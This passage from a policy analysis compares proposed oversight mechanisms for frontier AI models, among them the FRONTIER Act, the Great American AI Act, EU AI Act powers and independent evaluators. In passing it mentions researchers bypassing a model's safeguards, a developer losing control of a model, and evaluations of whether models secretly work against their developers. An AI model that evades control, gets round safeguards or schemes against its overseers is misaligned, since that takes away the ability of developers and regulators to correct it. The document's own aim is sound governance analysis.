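De Mooy's five questions would have helped Anthropic most directly. She asks what makes a model covered, how long a review can last, who gets access and why, how a developer can challenge a decision, and what the public will learn. Under her proposal, a review would have to end in one of a fixed set of outcomes, each with written reasons. If time ran out, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power. That default would stop officials from delaying a model indefinitely by doing nothing, though an understaffed testing centre might then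 let a dangerous model through. De Mooy also wants an inspector general or Congress to be told when officials fail to report, and the scheme to expire if the failures continue. Without some such consequence, officials could ignore the questions.

The FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Lori Trahan wrote with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would turn many of these ideas into law. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. At a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order.

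The June controls lasted 18 days, so the bill would have allowed a longer suspension. But under the bill, Anthropic would have known what to fix, and the order could have covered all users instead of only foreigners. The hearing would also have addressed the question the two sides never settled. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Help with a cyber weapon counts only if it is not publicly available. Anthropic would have argued that much weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do, and Lutnick would have had to answer with evidence.

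The bill would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but they could still use other laws by giving a different reason. Lutnick had already cited foreign military intelligence in his letter, and he could have cited it again to keep using export law. The bill also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so it would do little about the government's own use of a dangerous model.

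For the July incidents, the bill's reporting rules would have been more useful than its emergency powers. Losing control of a model is a reportable incident by itself, so OpenAI could not have waited to see whether anyone was hurt before reporting it. But the reports would have gone to a Commerce Department official and to state attorneys general who had opted in, so Australia might still have had to wait for one of them to pass on the news.

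Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but noticed another weakness. In its statement of 23 July, Fathom (2026) asked for powers to make companies fix gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revision that would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). That power would have suited the June case much better than a suspension, because Commerce could have ordered Anthropic to block the bypass by a deadline while customers kept using the model.

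The revision would also let stronger state laws survive, and the bill may lose its Republican co-author as a result. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. The full text had not appeared by the end of November. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January will have to be reintroduced.

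The **Great American AI Act** would mainly strengthen CAISI, the federal centre that tests models. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that it would establish the centre in law and authorise $100 million a year for three years, ten times its present budget. With that money, the centre could have tried the Amazon bypass on harder code within days. The legal basis would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre, but neither change would make it publish. The House Science Committee approved the bill on the centre in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the package had reached the House floor by mid-September.

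Under **European law**, a developer can read in advance what powers a regulator has. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, itself or through independent experts, and request access through the API or to the source code. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. On the Act's original timetable, the Commission could not enforce these powers until 2 August 2026, which was too late for June. The powers also apply to companies that sell in Europe, not to the US Commerce Department, so the Commission could not have used them to make Lutnick restore European access.

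### Who pays the outside assessors

Most of the other remedies rely on **outside assessors**, whose independence depends largely on who pays them and who can dismiss them.

| Assessor | Who chooses and pays | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|
| Federally funded research centres | Pentagon | Pentagon |
| FRONTIER Act verifiers | Developer, from a list of licensed organisations | Commerce, by revoking the licence |
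| OpenAI's four evaluators | OpenAI chooses them | OpenAI |

The main attraction of the federally funded centres is that they would not depend on any developer whose model they test. The Federation of American Scientists compares them with the assessors who check cloud services for the government while agency officials make the final decision. But the Pentagon sponsors the centres the Federation names, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. The centres could credibly tell the NSA that a developer was wrong, but might find it harder to say that the Pentagon was.

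Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could lose its licence if models it had checked turned out to lack adequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would help counter the developer's influence by giving the verifier a reason to report bad news to the client that pays it. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a verifier.

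OpenAI's November agreements have no such protection, but they are already in place. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each evaluator will do. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research will check whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will help analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

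Depending on the task, the evaluators can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Access of this kind might have uncovered the agents' notes in May, and it begins well before a government review would. But as the Associated Press points out, developers can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. The agreements are most useful if the evaluators can publish a conclusion that OpenAI dislikes and still evaluate the next model.

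The agreements also count towards OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord, which calls for independent assessment of the company's safety controls. The administration has not said how it will monitor whether companies keep their promises. The Accord binds only the companies, so it would not have required Lutnick to explain his letter.

State audits have the same limit. Illinois will require an independent auditor to check each year whether a developer follows its own safeguards, which may catch a company that doesn't. But a state can't make a federal department give reasons, and an annual audit is too slow for a dispute that lasts 18 days.

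Congress may get some answers before it passes any of these bills. A committee can issue a subpoena without the president's signature or the votes to override his veto, one of which a new law would need. Democrats take over both chambers in January, and Lau and colleagues report that the party plans to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Its committees could also demand the August framework, read any classified parts in private, and ask the testing centre's officials to say who told them to stop publishing.
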